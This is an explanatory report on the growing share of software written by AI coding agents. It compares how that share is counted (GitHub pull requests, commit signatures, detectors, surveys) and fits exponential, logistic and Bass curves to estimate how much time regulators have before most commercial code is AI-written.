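# How fast AI-written commercial software may spread, and how much time governance has to act

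## What AI-written commercial software is and why the speed of its spread matters

AI-written commercial software is software that a company sells, licenses or runs as a paid service, and whose code an artificial intelligence (AI) system wrote, at least in first draft. In 2021, AI tools could suggest a line or a short function as a programmer typed. By September 2026, AI systems were drafting more than 40% of the changes that developers proposed on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

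To regulate AI-written code, a legislature, standards body or app store has to draft a requirement, settle its wording and give companies time to comply. For a law, that can take years. Will these rules apply before most commercial software is AI-written, and if they come later, does the delay do any harm?

### How companies make and sell software

Software begins as source code, text in a programming language that people can read and edit. A computer runs a translated version of it. Companies that sell programs for customers to install, as Microsoft does with Windows and Office, have usually shipped only the translated version and kept the source code private, a practice called closed source. Recovering readable code from the translated version is slow and often impossible. Since about 2000, a growing number of vendors have instead run the program on servers they control and had customers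 pay for access. This model, software as a service, had become the main way of delivering applications by 2023. Some vendors publish their source code and charge for support. In all these cases, an extra copy costs almost nothing, but writing and maintaining the code takes costly labour, so a cheaper way to write code matters a great deal to this industry.

Suppose a company that sells invoicing software learns that its program applies the wrong tax rate to refunds. The company keeps the code in a repository, which stores the project's files and the history of changes to them. A programmer first makes a branch, a parallel version of the project where a mistake cannot affect the main one. She corrects the tax calculation and saves the correction as a commit, which GitHub's glossary defines as an individual change to a file or set of files. Each commit has a unique ID and records who made it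 and when. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the main version.

Her colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them and perhaps ask for a different approach. Meanwhile, automated checks build the program and run its tests, a practice programmers call continuous integration. Once the reviewers approve and the checks pass, someone merges the change. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the same stages for any project: branch, commit, open, review, merge. Review gives a second person the chance to catch an error, and many of the worries about AI-written code are about whether anyone still reviews it properly.

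The invoicing company still has to release a merged change before customers can use it, either by updating its own servers or by sending out a new version for customers to install. In *GitHub Universe*, Constantin (2026) describes the software development life cycle as running from planning through coding, testing and release, so coding is only one part of it. Jay Parikh, an executive at GitHub's owner Microsoft, made a similar point in October 2026: "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters" (quoted in EconoTimes).

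Anyone can view a public code repository, but only the owner and people the owner admits can view a private one. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported that 63% of repositories on GitHub were public in 2025, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones. Not all private work is commercial, but companies that sell closed-source products keep their code in private repositories on GitHub or in similar stores elsewhere.

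This makes AI-written code harder to govern. Outsiders can look for signs of AI in public projects but can only guess about private ones. Flaws are also harder to find from outside. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025), a legal analysis of AI-generated code, points out that researchers must reverse engineer a closed-source product before they can examine it, and that customers and regulators have the same difficulty. Private projects also depend on public libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs, so a company that bans AI tools may still ship AI-written code from a library.

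### From line completion to coding agents

GitHub Copilot was the first widely known AI programming tool of the current kind. GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview in June of that year, describing an "AI pair programmer" that used the code already in front of the programmer to suggest whole lines or entire functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). It ran on Codex, a model from the AI company OpenAI, whose training data included a large amount of public source code. The programmer judged each suggestion as it appeared.

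Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text on request, then increased how much of a programming job AI could do at once. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) traces a progression from completing code within a line, to generating whole functions or files from a description in ordinary language, to carrying out an entire task. GitHub's Copilot followed that course, and in May 2025 GitHub opened a public preview of a Copilot coding agent to which developers could assign an issue (a written note of a bug or a wanted feature), much as they would to a colleague (GitHub, 2025).

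With such a tool, the invoicing company's programmer doesn't need to open the tax calculation code. She writes a note that refunds are taxed at the wrong rate and assigns it to the agent. The agent works in its own environment on remote servers, where it searches the repository, edits the files, and runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that flags suspect or untidy code. It then requests her review. She can ask for changes in a comment, and the agent makes them.

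A coding agent is an AI system that takes an instruction, edits files, runs tests and proposes a finished change. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines such a system as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, towards a given goal. In each round, the model produces text, and an ordinary program called the harness checks that text for a request to use a tool, such as a command to run the tests. The harness carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model, and the next round begins. If a test fails, the model receives the error message, so the agent can correct its own code without a person stepping in. The loop stops when the model's output marks the task as complete.

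A completion tool, which has no such loop, makes a suggestion and a person decides what happens next, dozens of times an hour. With an agent, the person makes most decisions at the start of the task, when giving the instruction, and at the end, when reviewing the result. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes the programmer's job as having shifted rather than disappeared, with more time spent directing agents and checking their work.

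### AI-written code and vibe coding

AI-written code is code whose first version an AI system produced, whether or not a person later reviewed or edited it. If an agent drafts a 200-line change and an engineer spends a day on it and rewrites a quarter, the change still counts. So does a single line that a programmer accepted from a completion tool, which makes the category wider than the output of coding agents. The definition can be hard to apply because finished code need not carry any mark of where it came from. Researchers mostly look for traces that agents leave behind. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares pull requests with and without such traces, therefore treats its "human-authored" group as primarily, not exclusively, the work of people.

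Vibe coding means describing software to an AI model in plain language and accepting the code it generates without reading most of it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in February 2025 in a post about his own habits. He accepted every change without looking at it, pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and asked for random changes when a bug would not go away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but later users of the phrase have tended to drop that qualification.

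The meaning has drifted since. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, notes that many experienced programmers now have language models write all their code but still read it and care about its structure. The entry proposes calling this "agentic programming", but acknowledges that many people use "vibe coding" for both practices. An opinion article with the same title, Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe Coding*, uses the phrase for almost any development in which agents plan and carry out the work. The narrow sense is more useful for thinking about rules. If two engineers read an agent's change before they merge it, the result is AI-written but not vibe-coded, and a rule that requires human review would require nothing new of them, though it would forbid vibe coding.

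Kemper expects the two practices to converge, with AI writing more and more of the code while engineers focus on review and testing. That is plausible for firms that can afford the engineers, but customers usually won't be able to tell whether a product came from such a firm.

### What people worry about

Three public concerns recur in the debate. The first is that AI systems can produce code with flaws that attackers exploit. *The VibeSec Reckoning* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech traced 35 newly catalogued vulnerabilities to AI-generated code in March 2026 alone. The second is that responsibility is unclear, since most organisations cannot see which AI systems contribute to their software, according to *Vibe Coding and the AI Security Governance Gap* from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. The third is that some products may end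 up with nobody who understands them well enough to repair them. The entry on Fowler's site warns that generated code that no one reads can grow so tangled that even a language model has trouble changing it.

People wrote insecure and unmaintainable software long before 2021, and vendors disclaimed responsibility for it. But if the AI-written share rises quickly, a great deal of such code can reach customers before anyone has settled what its makers owe them. Kemper suggests that if legislators and agencies did nothing, vibe coding might still be restrained by vendors' fear of having to pay damages or customers' refusal to buy. In Kemper's account, neither has worked especially well for software so far, because companies limit their warranties and buyers cannot fully judge how secure a product is.

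### The governance window

Whether rules come in time is a question about two dates, and a subtraction puts it in a form that people can argue about. The governance window is the date on which adoption passes a chosen threshold, minus the date on which a rule could start to apply:

governance window = adoption date − rule date

In a hypothetical example, a government proposes in January 2027 that software vendors must record which of their code is AI-written and who reviewed it. Debate, a vote and time for companies to prepare take two and a half years, so the duty applies from July 2029. If AI systems come to write half of all new commercial code in January 2031, the window is 18 months. If they reach that level in January 2029 instead, the window is minus six months, because vendors have no duty to keep these records until half a year later.

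The rule could still be useful if the window is negative, because it would cover everything that vendors write from July 2029 onwards, and a positive window would not guarantee that the rule is good. The window also depends on choices made before any forecasting, such as whether to set the threshold at half or nearly all, and whether to measure new code or code in use. The AI-written share of new code, which programmers add in a given period, will run ahead of the AI-written share of code in use, which includes all the older code that is still running.

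People already argue this way, but they seldom give both dates. Infosecurity Magazine pairs a projection that AI will generate 95% of code by 2030 with the warning that "organizations face a narrow window to build effective governance". Here "governance" means companies' internal controls: human security review before code goes live, risk classification of AI-generated code, automated tracking of what AI contributed, a named executive responsible for the risks, and developer training. Companies can adopt these controls without waiting for a parliament, so they could have ample time to do so even if a law on the same subject would already come too late.

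A checklist for security managers from the same magazine, which Kapernikov's *When Vibe Coding Meets The Real World Security Governance* reproduces, is more urgent. It cites the head of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, who told a 2026 industry conference that the field should seize the opportunity to develop safeguards for vibe coding. The checklist then says security teams cannot wait for the new methods to be validated and standardised and "must act now".

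The "narrow window" claim is hard to test because it includes a date for adoption but none for when controls could be in place, so there is no way to calculate the window's length. It is also unclear whether the 95% refers to new code or to all code in use, which could reach that share years apart. The window may also be narrower than claimed. If the AI-written share reaches 95% in 2030, it will have passed 50% earlier, and that earlier date is the deadline if the aim is to have rules in force before most code is AI-written.

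## How much software AI writes now, and how it is counted

Any forecast of when most commercial software will be AI-written needs a starting value, and the figures published for 2026 range from under 1% to 75%. They vary this much mostly because people count different things. GitHub counts pull requests. Outside researchers count commits that carry an agent's signature, or projects where an agent has left some trace. Survey firms ask programmers about their habits, and a few large companies announce a share for their own code without explaining how they calculated it.

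### Pull requests across GitHub

GitHub has the broadest data because it can see private repositories as well as public ones. The figure of more than 40% for September comes from its latest Octoverse report, a yearly tally of activity on the site, published on 28 October 2026. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. EconoTimes notes that the report's totals generally cover both public and private work. Activity picked up around June, when models improved, agent tools spread and more agents began to run on remote servers, but GitHub did not single out one cause.

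The 40% refers to pull requests whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect. According to Rojas, GitHub says that this is not a share of lines of code and that detected use is a minimum. A one-word fix counts as much as a new payment system. The figure includes drafts that engineers largely rewrote and, apparently, drafts that reviewers rejected. It excludes pull requests opened by a person, even if a completion tool supplied half the lines.

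Agents' share of new lines of code is probably higher than their share of pull requests. About 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, and *Agentic Much?* found that commits made with agents in public projects were larger than those made by people alone. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, since an agent may write 60 lines for something an experienced programmer would do in 20.

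GitHub's figures also allow a rough check on how much agent work goes undetected. If 110 million is six times the March number, agents started about 18 million pull requests in March. That was 17% of all pull requests, so the total was about 108 million. The right-hand column below shows the result of the same division for September.

| Pull requests in the month | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
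| With a detected agent | about 18 million | 110 million |
| Share with a detected agent | 17% | more than 40% |
| All pull requests | about 108 million | up to 275 million |
| Without a detected agent | about 90 million | up to 165 million |

The September totals are upper limits because GitHub gave the share only as "more than 40%". If the share were 45%, for instance, the bottom figure would be 134 million. Pull requests with no detected agent would still have risen by about half in six months, compared with 83% at a 40% share.

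New users cannot easily explain that increase, because the number of developers on GitHub grows by only about a quarter a year. GitHub's 2025 report counted more than 180 million, of whom over 36 million had joined in the past year. Some of the increase may come from older kinds of bot, which open pull requests to update a project's libraries, and some from people who work faster with completion tools. The other possible source is undetected agents. If they account for the whole increase, agents started about 185 million of the 275 million pull requests in September, or 67%. The true share that month was probably between 40% and two thirds, but it could have been higher, since some of March's 90 million must also have been undetected agent work.

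The March estimate has some outside support. Claw Times (2026) cites a figure from the technology publication The Information of more than 17 million agent pull requests in March, up from roughly 4 million in September 2025. Claw Times got the figure third-hand, but it is close to the 18 million implied by GitHub's own numbers.

GitHub's commit totals are much less useful. *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu, gives 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. Because the total more than doubled in one month, any share based on it depends on which month one picks. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* raises the question of whether AI now makes most code and answers that "we now have exact figures behind that statement". But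 the figures it gives are growth rates, a sixfold rise in commits and a fourfold rise in merged pull requests over a year, which don't show how much of the code AI wrote.

Two counts of GitHub commits over overlapping periods differ so much that they cannot use the same definition of "commit". In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that there were 1 billion commits in 2025 (quoted in Willison 2026). According to Rojas, the October 2025 Octoverse report gave 12.9 billion for the 12 months to September 2025.

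### Commits that carry an agent's signature

Bot accounts, which are GitHub accounts that belong to a tool instead of a person, are the easiest traces of agents to recognise in public repositories. In *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, Tianzhou (2026) counted 88,943 public pull requests from Copilot's account in the 30 days to 10 March 2026. Adding Devin and Jules, two other agents with their own accounts, brings the total to about 94,000. GitHub's figures imply nearly 200 times as many for March. Part of the difference is private work, but Tianzhou also points out that many agents work under the account of the person who runs them, so a count of bots misses them. Tianzhou's other headline result, that AI tools open 9–10% of bot pull requests, is easy to misread as a share of all pull requests.

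Many agents also sign their commits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally adds a line to the commit message that names it as co-author, and anyone can search public repositories for that line. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports a count by the developer Paul Kinlan. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code signed about 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits (0.7%). In the week of 16 March 2026, it signed 2.6 million of 57.8 million (4.5%). All AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5%.

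Those totals include abandoned experiments on GitHub. To measure AI disclosure in software that other software depends on, *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used packages (downloadable libraries). The share of commits declaring AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, and averaged 2.93% over the year (17,279 of 589,798 commits).

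For the first half of 2026, the same search found 4.13%, while Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found less than 1%. O'Grady examined fifteen large projects and counted two kinds of declaration (an agent as author or an AI tool as co-author). The wider search covered thousands of projects and counted four kinds. The choice of projects and signals was therefore enough to change the result more than fourfold, for the same months and similar software.

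Counts of this kind are nearly always too low. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks the marks agents leave on public GitHub each day, and its *Methodology* lists the ways a mark can go missing. Teams can switch signatures off. A squash merge, which combines all the commits in a branch into one, removes the agent's credit. Of the 34 agents Amplifying follows, 12 leave no public signal it can detect because they work entirely under the developer's own identity. False alarms are rare by comparison. Manual checks from *Agentic Much?*, which Amplifying cites, put them at 0.25–2%, depending on the type of trace.

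Signature counts also depend heavily on one product's default setting. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the 225.8 million signed commits and pull requests in the December 2026 edition of the index from Amplifying (2026). Claude Code is popular, but it also signs its work by default, and Amplifying warns that agents that do this look far bigger than similarly popular agents that rarely sign. If Anthropic turned that default off, most of the measured AI share of public commits could disappear within weeks, even if AI were writing as much of the code as before.

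Amplifying also samples pull requests, a measure closer to GitHub's own unit. It found an agent's mark on 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled up to 27 September 2026, 21% in the sample up to 31 October and 17.8% of the 1,990 it examined for 1 December. Programmers probably didn't give up agents that autumn. Each sample consists of the 1,000 most recent public pull requests, which is only a minute or two of traffic at September's pace, so a burst of activity from one automated account can shift the result. Amplifying combines samples from seven days to reduce this effect, but that doesn't seem to be enough. Its larger running totals for some agents can also swing by 30–40% from one measurement to the next.

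### Projects with any trace of an agent

Another approach is to count the projects that use agents at all. *Agentic Much?* searches for three kinds of trace: commits signed by agents, pull requests from agents, and files that configure an agent or give it standing instructions. One common file of this last kind, AGENTS.md, describes the project's layout, how to run its tests and which habits to avoid. Such files are useful evidence because they remain in the project even when a team has turned signatures off.

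To exclude toy projects, the researchers counted only GitHub projects that had at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and that were not copies of other projects. On 21 February 2026, between 22.2% and 28.7% of the 128,018 projects that qualified showed signs of agent use. When they repeated the analysis in early April, the range was 26.5–32.9%.

In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) then applied the same filters to 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and found signs of agent use in 71.8–76.2% of them. The lower figure counts 7,680 projects with an agent file, or with a setting that tells the repository to ignore one, plus 1,510 with signed commits or pull requests but no such file. The upper figure allows for hidden use. Only 73% of the projects with agent files had any visible agent commits, so Robbes and colleagues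 assumed the same rate for agent-using projects without those files and scaled the 1,510 up to about 2,062.

It would be a mistake to read this as "AI writes 72% of new software". A project counts as an adopter if it has a single trace, even if people wrote nearly everything in it. Among adopters, the median share of commits with an agent's mark was close to 30% in the new projects and 10% in the older ones. For the older projects, a third of projects times a tenth of commits gives about 3%, which is in the same region as the 5% of public commits that carry a signature. (The multiplication is crude, since a median is not an average, but it shows that the two results are compatible.)

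The filters may have a different effect on young projects, favouring those built with agents. A ten-year-old project has had plenty of time to reach 100 commits, but one that began in September 2025 had about seven months. A person who codes at weekends may well not make that many commits in that time, whereas an agent can do so in days. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may over-select projects built with agents. The effect should be strongest among the newest projects, and they found agent files in 72% of those, compared with 44% of projects about half a year old.

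The new projects are unusual in other ways too. Many are tools for coding agents, written with coding agents. One individual created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft did over the same period. Java, which is widely used in business software, appears in 0.7% of the new adopting projects, compared with 3.1% of the older ones. Microsoft's repositories are probably a better guide to commercial practice, and 63% of its 52 new projects had agent files, compared with 31% of its 934 older ones.

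Robbes and colleagues also found evidence that agents wrote many of the commits that carry no agent's mark. The median commit classed as human added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Agent-marked commits grew much less, from 30 lines to 42. The researchers find it implausible that people suddenly began to write commits three times as long, and they suspect that many of these came from agents whose signatures were turned off. That fits with the unexplained rise in GitHub's "undetected" pull requests between March and September.

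### Why March 2026 gives both 5% and 17%

Kinlan's count puts the AI share at about 5% for March 2026, and GitHub's puts it at 17%. Both can be right.

First, the two measures cover different repositories. Kinlan counted 57.8 million public commits in a week of March, and a few weeks later Daigle put the total for the whole platform at 275 million a week, so Kinlan's count covered only about a fifth of commits. If nothing else differed between the two measures, private repositories would need an AI share of about 20%, four times the public rate, to bring the overall figure up to 17%. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, though companies do pay for agent subscriptions that many hobbyists do without.

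The measured share also depends on whether one counts commits or pull requests. A person working alone on a small project often saves commits straight to the main version and never opens a pull request, while agents commonly deliver their work as one. The software developer Simon Willison writes that most changes to his projects now arrive as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, opened for him, and that he uses them to bundle commits together (Willison). As this would suggest, agents have a larger share of pull requests than of commits in widely used open-source projects. AI World (2026) found that agents had co-authored 10% of pull requests in critical open-source projects in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. The search of critical packages found a share of 5.32% of commits two months later. The two lists of projects are not identical, but agents' share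 of pull requests seems to be about twice their share of commits.

If changing the unit raises the public share from 5% to 10%, private repositories would need a share of about 19% to account for the remaining difference, which is roughly double the public rate instead of four times. GitHub may also identify agents from records that only it can access, which would narrow the difference further.

A growth rate therefore has to be calculated from a single measure. GitHub's own series rises from 17% to just over 40% in six months, a factor of about 2.4. Comparing 5% from the March count of commits with 40% from the September count of pull requests would give a factor of eight, which implies much faster adoption than any of the evidence supports.

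### Recognising AI-written code by its style

The counting methods described so far depend on traces left by AI tools, but completion tools leave none. When a programmer accepts a suggested function or pastes one from a chat window, the commit looks the same as if she had typed it. Researchers can use a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to try to identify such code from its text alone.

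Simone Daniotti and colleagues built a detector of AI-written code for their 2025 paper *Who Is Using AI to Code?* They trained it on Python functions written by people and by language models, then ran it on about 80 million GitHub commits made by 200,000 developers from 2018 to 2024. They estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States. The estimates were lower for Germany (24.3%), India (21.6%) and China (11.7%).

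These results predate the general release of agents such as Copilot's, but they show how much the trace counts miss. The estimate of 30% at the end of 2024 is six times the share of public commits that carried an AI signature 15 months later. The estimate covers functions in one language by American developers, who were ahead of most others, while the signature count covers commits in all languages. Those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, so a good deal of AI-written code evidently entered public repositories unmarked.

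Classifiers have weaknesses too. They may miss generated code that someone has edited, and they may flag code by a person who has picked up a model's habits. They also go out of date quickly, because each new generation of models writes a little differently from the ones a classifier was trained on. Their makers have to keep retraining them and checking them against code of known origin. As agents write more of the code, there is also less new code that anyone can confidently label as human.

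### What programmers and companies report

Surveys can reach people who work on private code. In the 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 90% of professional developers used coding agents every week. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells software that checks code for flaws, developers estimated that on average 42% of the code they committed was AI-generated or written with substantial AI help.

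The 90% figure measures the share of people using AI rather than the share of code it writes, so a developer who asks an agent to fix one test counts the same as one who hasn't written a line by hand in months. Sonar's question comes closer to measuring AI's share of code, but it relies on developers judging their own work, and it combines AI-generated code with code that AI only helped with. Such judgments can be badly wrong. *Agentic Much?* cites an experiment from early 2025 in which Becker and colleagues found that programmers using an AI tool believed it had made them faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Both survey companies also sell to the people they survey, and people who answer a survey about AI tools are likely to be more enthusiastic about them than those who don't.

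Large technology companies could measure this more accurately, because they can log every keystroke in their own editing tools. Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from more than a quarter in October 2024, and that engineers review what it produces. That would make Google one of the first big companies to pass any threshold set at half. But Google has calculated AI's share in more than one way. In June 2024 its engineers reported that AI completion supplied 50% of code characters, which they calculated by dividing the characters programmers accepted from AI by the total they accepted and typed. Four months later the company put the share at more than a quarter. AI use at Google surely didn't halve in that time, so the second figure must come from a different calculation.

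Other companies' figures are no easier to compare. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that AI had written perhaps 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. Taken literally, that includes old code as well as new and would be a much stronger claim than Google's, but he may well have meant only new code. According to *Agentic Much?*, Meta once reported that its completion tool generated 8% of code company-wide and that programmers accepted 22% of its suggestions. People still disagree about whether AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code in 2025, the share its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted for software in general. Much of that disagreement is about which code to count.

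There are still reasons to take Google's 75% seriously. The company has the data, and a badly wrong public statement would be awkward for a firm with shareholders. But Google sells AI, so it has an interest in showing that AI works. It is also a poor stand-in for the invoicing company in the earlier example, because it builds its own models and can adapt them to its own code. An ordinary software vendor is probably some way behind Google, although nobody has published figures showing how far.

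### The missing count of commercial software

No public data series measures the AI-written share of commercial software. GitHub's 40% figure comes closest in scale. Most activity on GitHub is private, but private repositories hold students' coursework, personal experiments and companies' internal scripts as well as commercial software. GitHub also cannot count the code that many vendors keep on other services or their own servers.

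Public pull requests lean towards hobbyists. From May to October 2026, those from Copilot's agent were 22% less frequent on weekend days than on weekdays, while those from Claude Code were 0.9% more frequent. Amplifying takes this as a sign of which tools companies use and which individuals use. If so, Claude Code, which dominates the public counts, is also the agent whose public work looks least like office work, and its growth there may be weak evidence of what vendors are doing.

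The closest thing to a series for commercial software comes from Jellyfish (2026), which sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams. It reported that agents opened nearly half of the pull requests at the top AI adopters in its data. Jellyfish counts a pull request if an agent's account opened it or made any of its commits. This excludes pull requests made by an agent running on an engineer's laptop under her own name, and includes those in which an agent made only one commit out of ten. A larger problem is that the figure covers only companies selected for heavy AI use, so it is closer to the upper end for the firms Jellyfish tracks than to a typical value.

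It isn't clear whether AI writes more or less of the code in commercial software than in other software. Companies can afford the best agents and have strong reasons to save on labour, but most of them work on large, old products, and in public repositories older projects were less than half as likely as new ones to show any trace of an agent. Tracking the commercial share properly would require a panel of vendors, chosen regardless of their enthusiasm for AI, to report how much of the code in their releases began as an AI draft. Until then, forecasters will have to start from GitHub's 40% and adjust it up for undetected agents and down for old products.

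## How an adoption curve is turned into a forecast

An adoption forecast starts from a measured share and applies a rule for how that share changes. GitHub's two figures, 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and just over 40% in September, are enough to try out the usual rules, though they count only detected first drafts on one platform. The calculations below use 40% for September and count time from the middle of each month.

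### Exponential growth

Suppose the share grows by the same percentage every month. Its path is then

s(t) = s₀ × e^(rt)

where s₀ is the share at the start, t is the number of months since then, r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. A forecaster needs only two measurements, made in the same way. The natural logarithm (ln) of their ratio, divided by the months between them, gives r:

r = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.17) ÷ 6 = 0.143 a month

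That is growth of about 15% a month, or a doubling every 4.9 months. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, February 2026) projected that Claude Code's share of public commits would rise from 4% to more than 20% by the end of the year, which implies a similar pace of at least 16% a month.

If the share of GitHub pull requests started by agents kept growing at 15% a month, it would pass 50% in early November 2026 and reach 100% in late March 2027, about 6.4 months after September. By April it would exceed 100%, which is impossible. An exponential is a fair approximation while a share is small, because nearly everyone is still a potential adopter. At 40%, it is already a poor way to forecast more than a month or two ahead.

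### The logistic curve

Growth has to slow as the work that people still do by hand runs out. The logistic curve includes this brake:

rate of change of s = k × s × (1 − s/L)

L is the ceiling, the highest share adoption would ever reach, and k is the initial growth rate. While s is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The monthly gain in percentage points is largest when s is half of L, the curve's midpoint, and shrinks towards zero as s approaches L.

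Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, used this curve for cases in which a new technology replaces an old one, and found that it fitted a wide variety of them. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve has a convenient form. The ratio s/(1−s), known as the odds, compares the new technology's share with the old one's, and the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

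ln(s/(1−s)) = a + kt

Here a is the log-odds at the start. For GitHub, the odds in March were 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205, whose logarithm is −1.586. In September they were 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667, whose logarithm is −0.405. The log-odds therefore rose by 1.18 in six months, or 0.197 a month.

A share of 50% has log-odds of zero, so GitHub's share would reach it 0.405 ÷ 0.197 = 2.1 months after September, in mid-November 2026. GitHub's report stops at September, so nobody outside the company can check this date yet. A share of 90% has log-odds of 2.197, which the line reaches after 13.2 months, in late October 2027. The climb from 50% to 90% takes about 11 months, the same as the climb from 10% to 50%.

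A second series gives a similar date. AI World put the agent share of pull requests in critical open-source projects at 2% in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, a rise of 0.242 a month in log-odds. At that rate, the share would reach 90% in November 2027, about a month later than in the GitHub projection. The match is mildly reassuring about the growth rate, but it isn't evidence for the ceiling, which both calculations set at 100% in advance.

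### Outside influence and imitation

The logistic curve treats adoption as contagious, so that every new user comes from contact with existing ones. Bass (1969) allowed for a second route and tested the resulting model on sales of eleven consumer durables. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

rate of change of F = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

The coefficient p stands for outside influence, which doesn't depend on how many others have adopted. Advertising is the usual example, and a manager's order to start using agents would work the same way. The coefficient q stands for imitation, as when a programmer tries an agent because a colleague likes hers. When p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve.

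For past products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q, the rate of imitation, about 0.38. The q for GitHub is 0.197 a month, or 2.4 a year, roughly six times that average. Agents are probably spreading faster than past products did, but the two values of q measure different things. The Bass model counts each buyer once, at the first purchase, whereas the share of pull requests also rises when people who already use agents give them more work.

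Two measurements are not enough to separate p from q, and the forecast depends on the split. If the ceiling stays at 100% and p is set at its historical average, GitHub's curve reaches 90% after 13.6 months instead of 13.2. If p is ten times higher, as if managers were behind much of the growth, it takes 18.5 months, until the end of March 2028. A stronger outside push makes the forecast later because it means less of the growth between March and September came from imitation, which speeds up as users accumulate.

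In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn say that estimating p, q and market size together requires at least four observations. They also warn that forecasters usually borrow typical values from products that succeeded, which makes any new product look promising. The basic model also assumes that q stays constant, which is hard to reconcile with the jump in GitHub activity around June 2026.

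### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose the ceiling is 60% of pull requests instead of 100%, because banks, makers of medical devices and other cautious firms keep writing much of their code by hand. The method is the same, but s/(L−s) replaces s/(1−s), where L is the ceiling, 0.6. The logarithm now rises from −0.928 to 0.693, or 0.270 a month. The agents' share reaches 50% after 3.4 months, in late December 2026, and never reaches 90%.

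| Curve through 17% and 40% | June 2026 | March 2027 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 26% | 94% | early November 2026 | early March 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 27% | 68% | mid-November 2026 | late October 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 27% | 63% | late November 2026 | never |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 28% | 55% | late December 2026 | never |

All four curves pass exactly through both of GitHub's figures, but by March 2027 they are almost 40 percentage points apart. A third figure, for June, would hardly have helped to choose between them, because they differ by only about two points that month and GitHub's phrase "more than 40%" is less precise than that.

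The date for 50% adoption differs by less than two months between the curves in the table, while the date for 90% depends almost entirely on the ceiling. For anyone planning rules, it is therefore much easier to forecast when adoption will reach half than when it will be nearly complete, provided the ceiling is well above half.

A forecaster also cannot put error bars on any of these dates. Once the ceiling is set, a logistic curve has two unknowns, and two measurements determine them exactly, leaving no scatter around the curve to show how noisy the data are. The perfect fit is not evidence that the forecast is right, because the same formula, fitted to Amplifying's falling autumn figures for public pull requests, predicts that use of coding agents will fall toward zero. The most a forecaster can do is vary the inputs. If September's share was really 45%, the curve with a 100% ceiling reaches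 90% in late July 2027, three months sooner.

More data from the early part of the curve would narrow the estimate of the growth rate but not of the ceiling. As Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), the ceiling L enters the logistic equation only through the bracket (1 − s/L), which stays close to 1 as long as s is small, whatever L is. In the open-source series, assuming a ceiling of 60% instead of 100% raises the growth rate only from 0.242 to 0.251 a month. Sandberg and colleagues also describe S-curves that grow purely exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. For these curves, the ceiling could not be determined from data below that point, even if the data were unlimited and perfectly accurate.

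Real adoption may well look more like that than like a logistic curve. The people who adopted agents first differ from those who haven't yet, so a start-up's enthusiasm in 2025 is weak evidence of how enthusiastic an insurer will be in 2028.

In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings of its first half. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04. This was an easy test, because the data did come from a logistic curve and the method considered no ceiling above 2.

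Actual products show the same bias. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), Van Den Bulte and Lilien fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. Each 10% increase in the observed number of adopters raised the estimated market size by about 5%. Their simulations suggest that in typical marketing work, forecasters may underestimate market size by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. They also note that the estimated market size is often suspiciously close to the last observed number of adopters.

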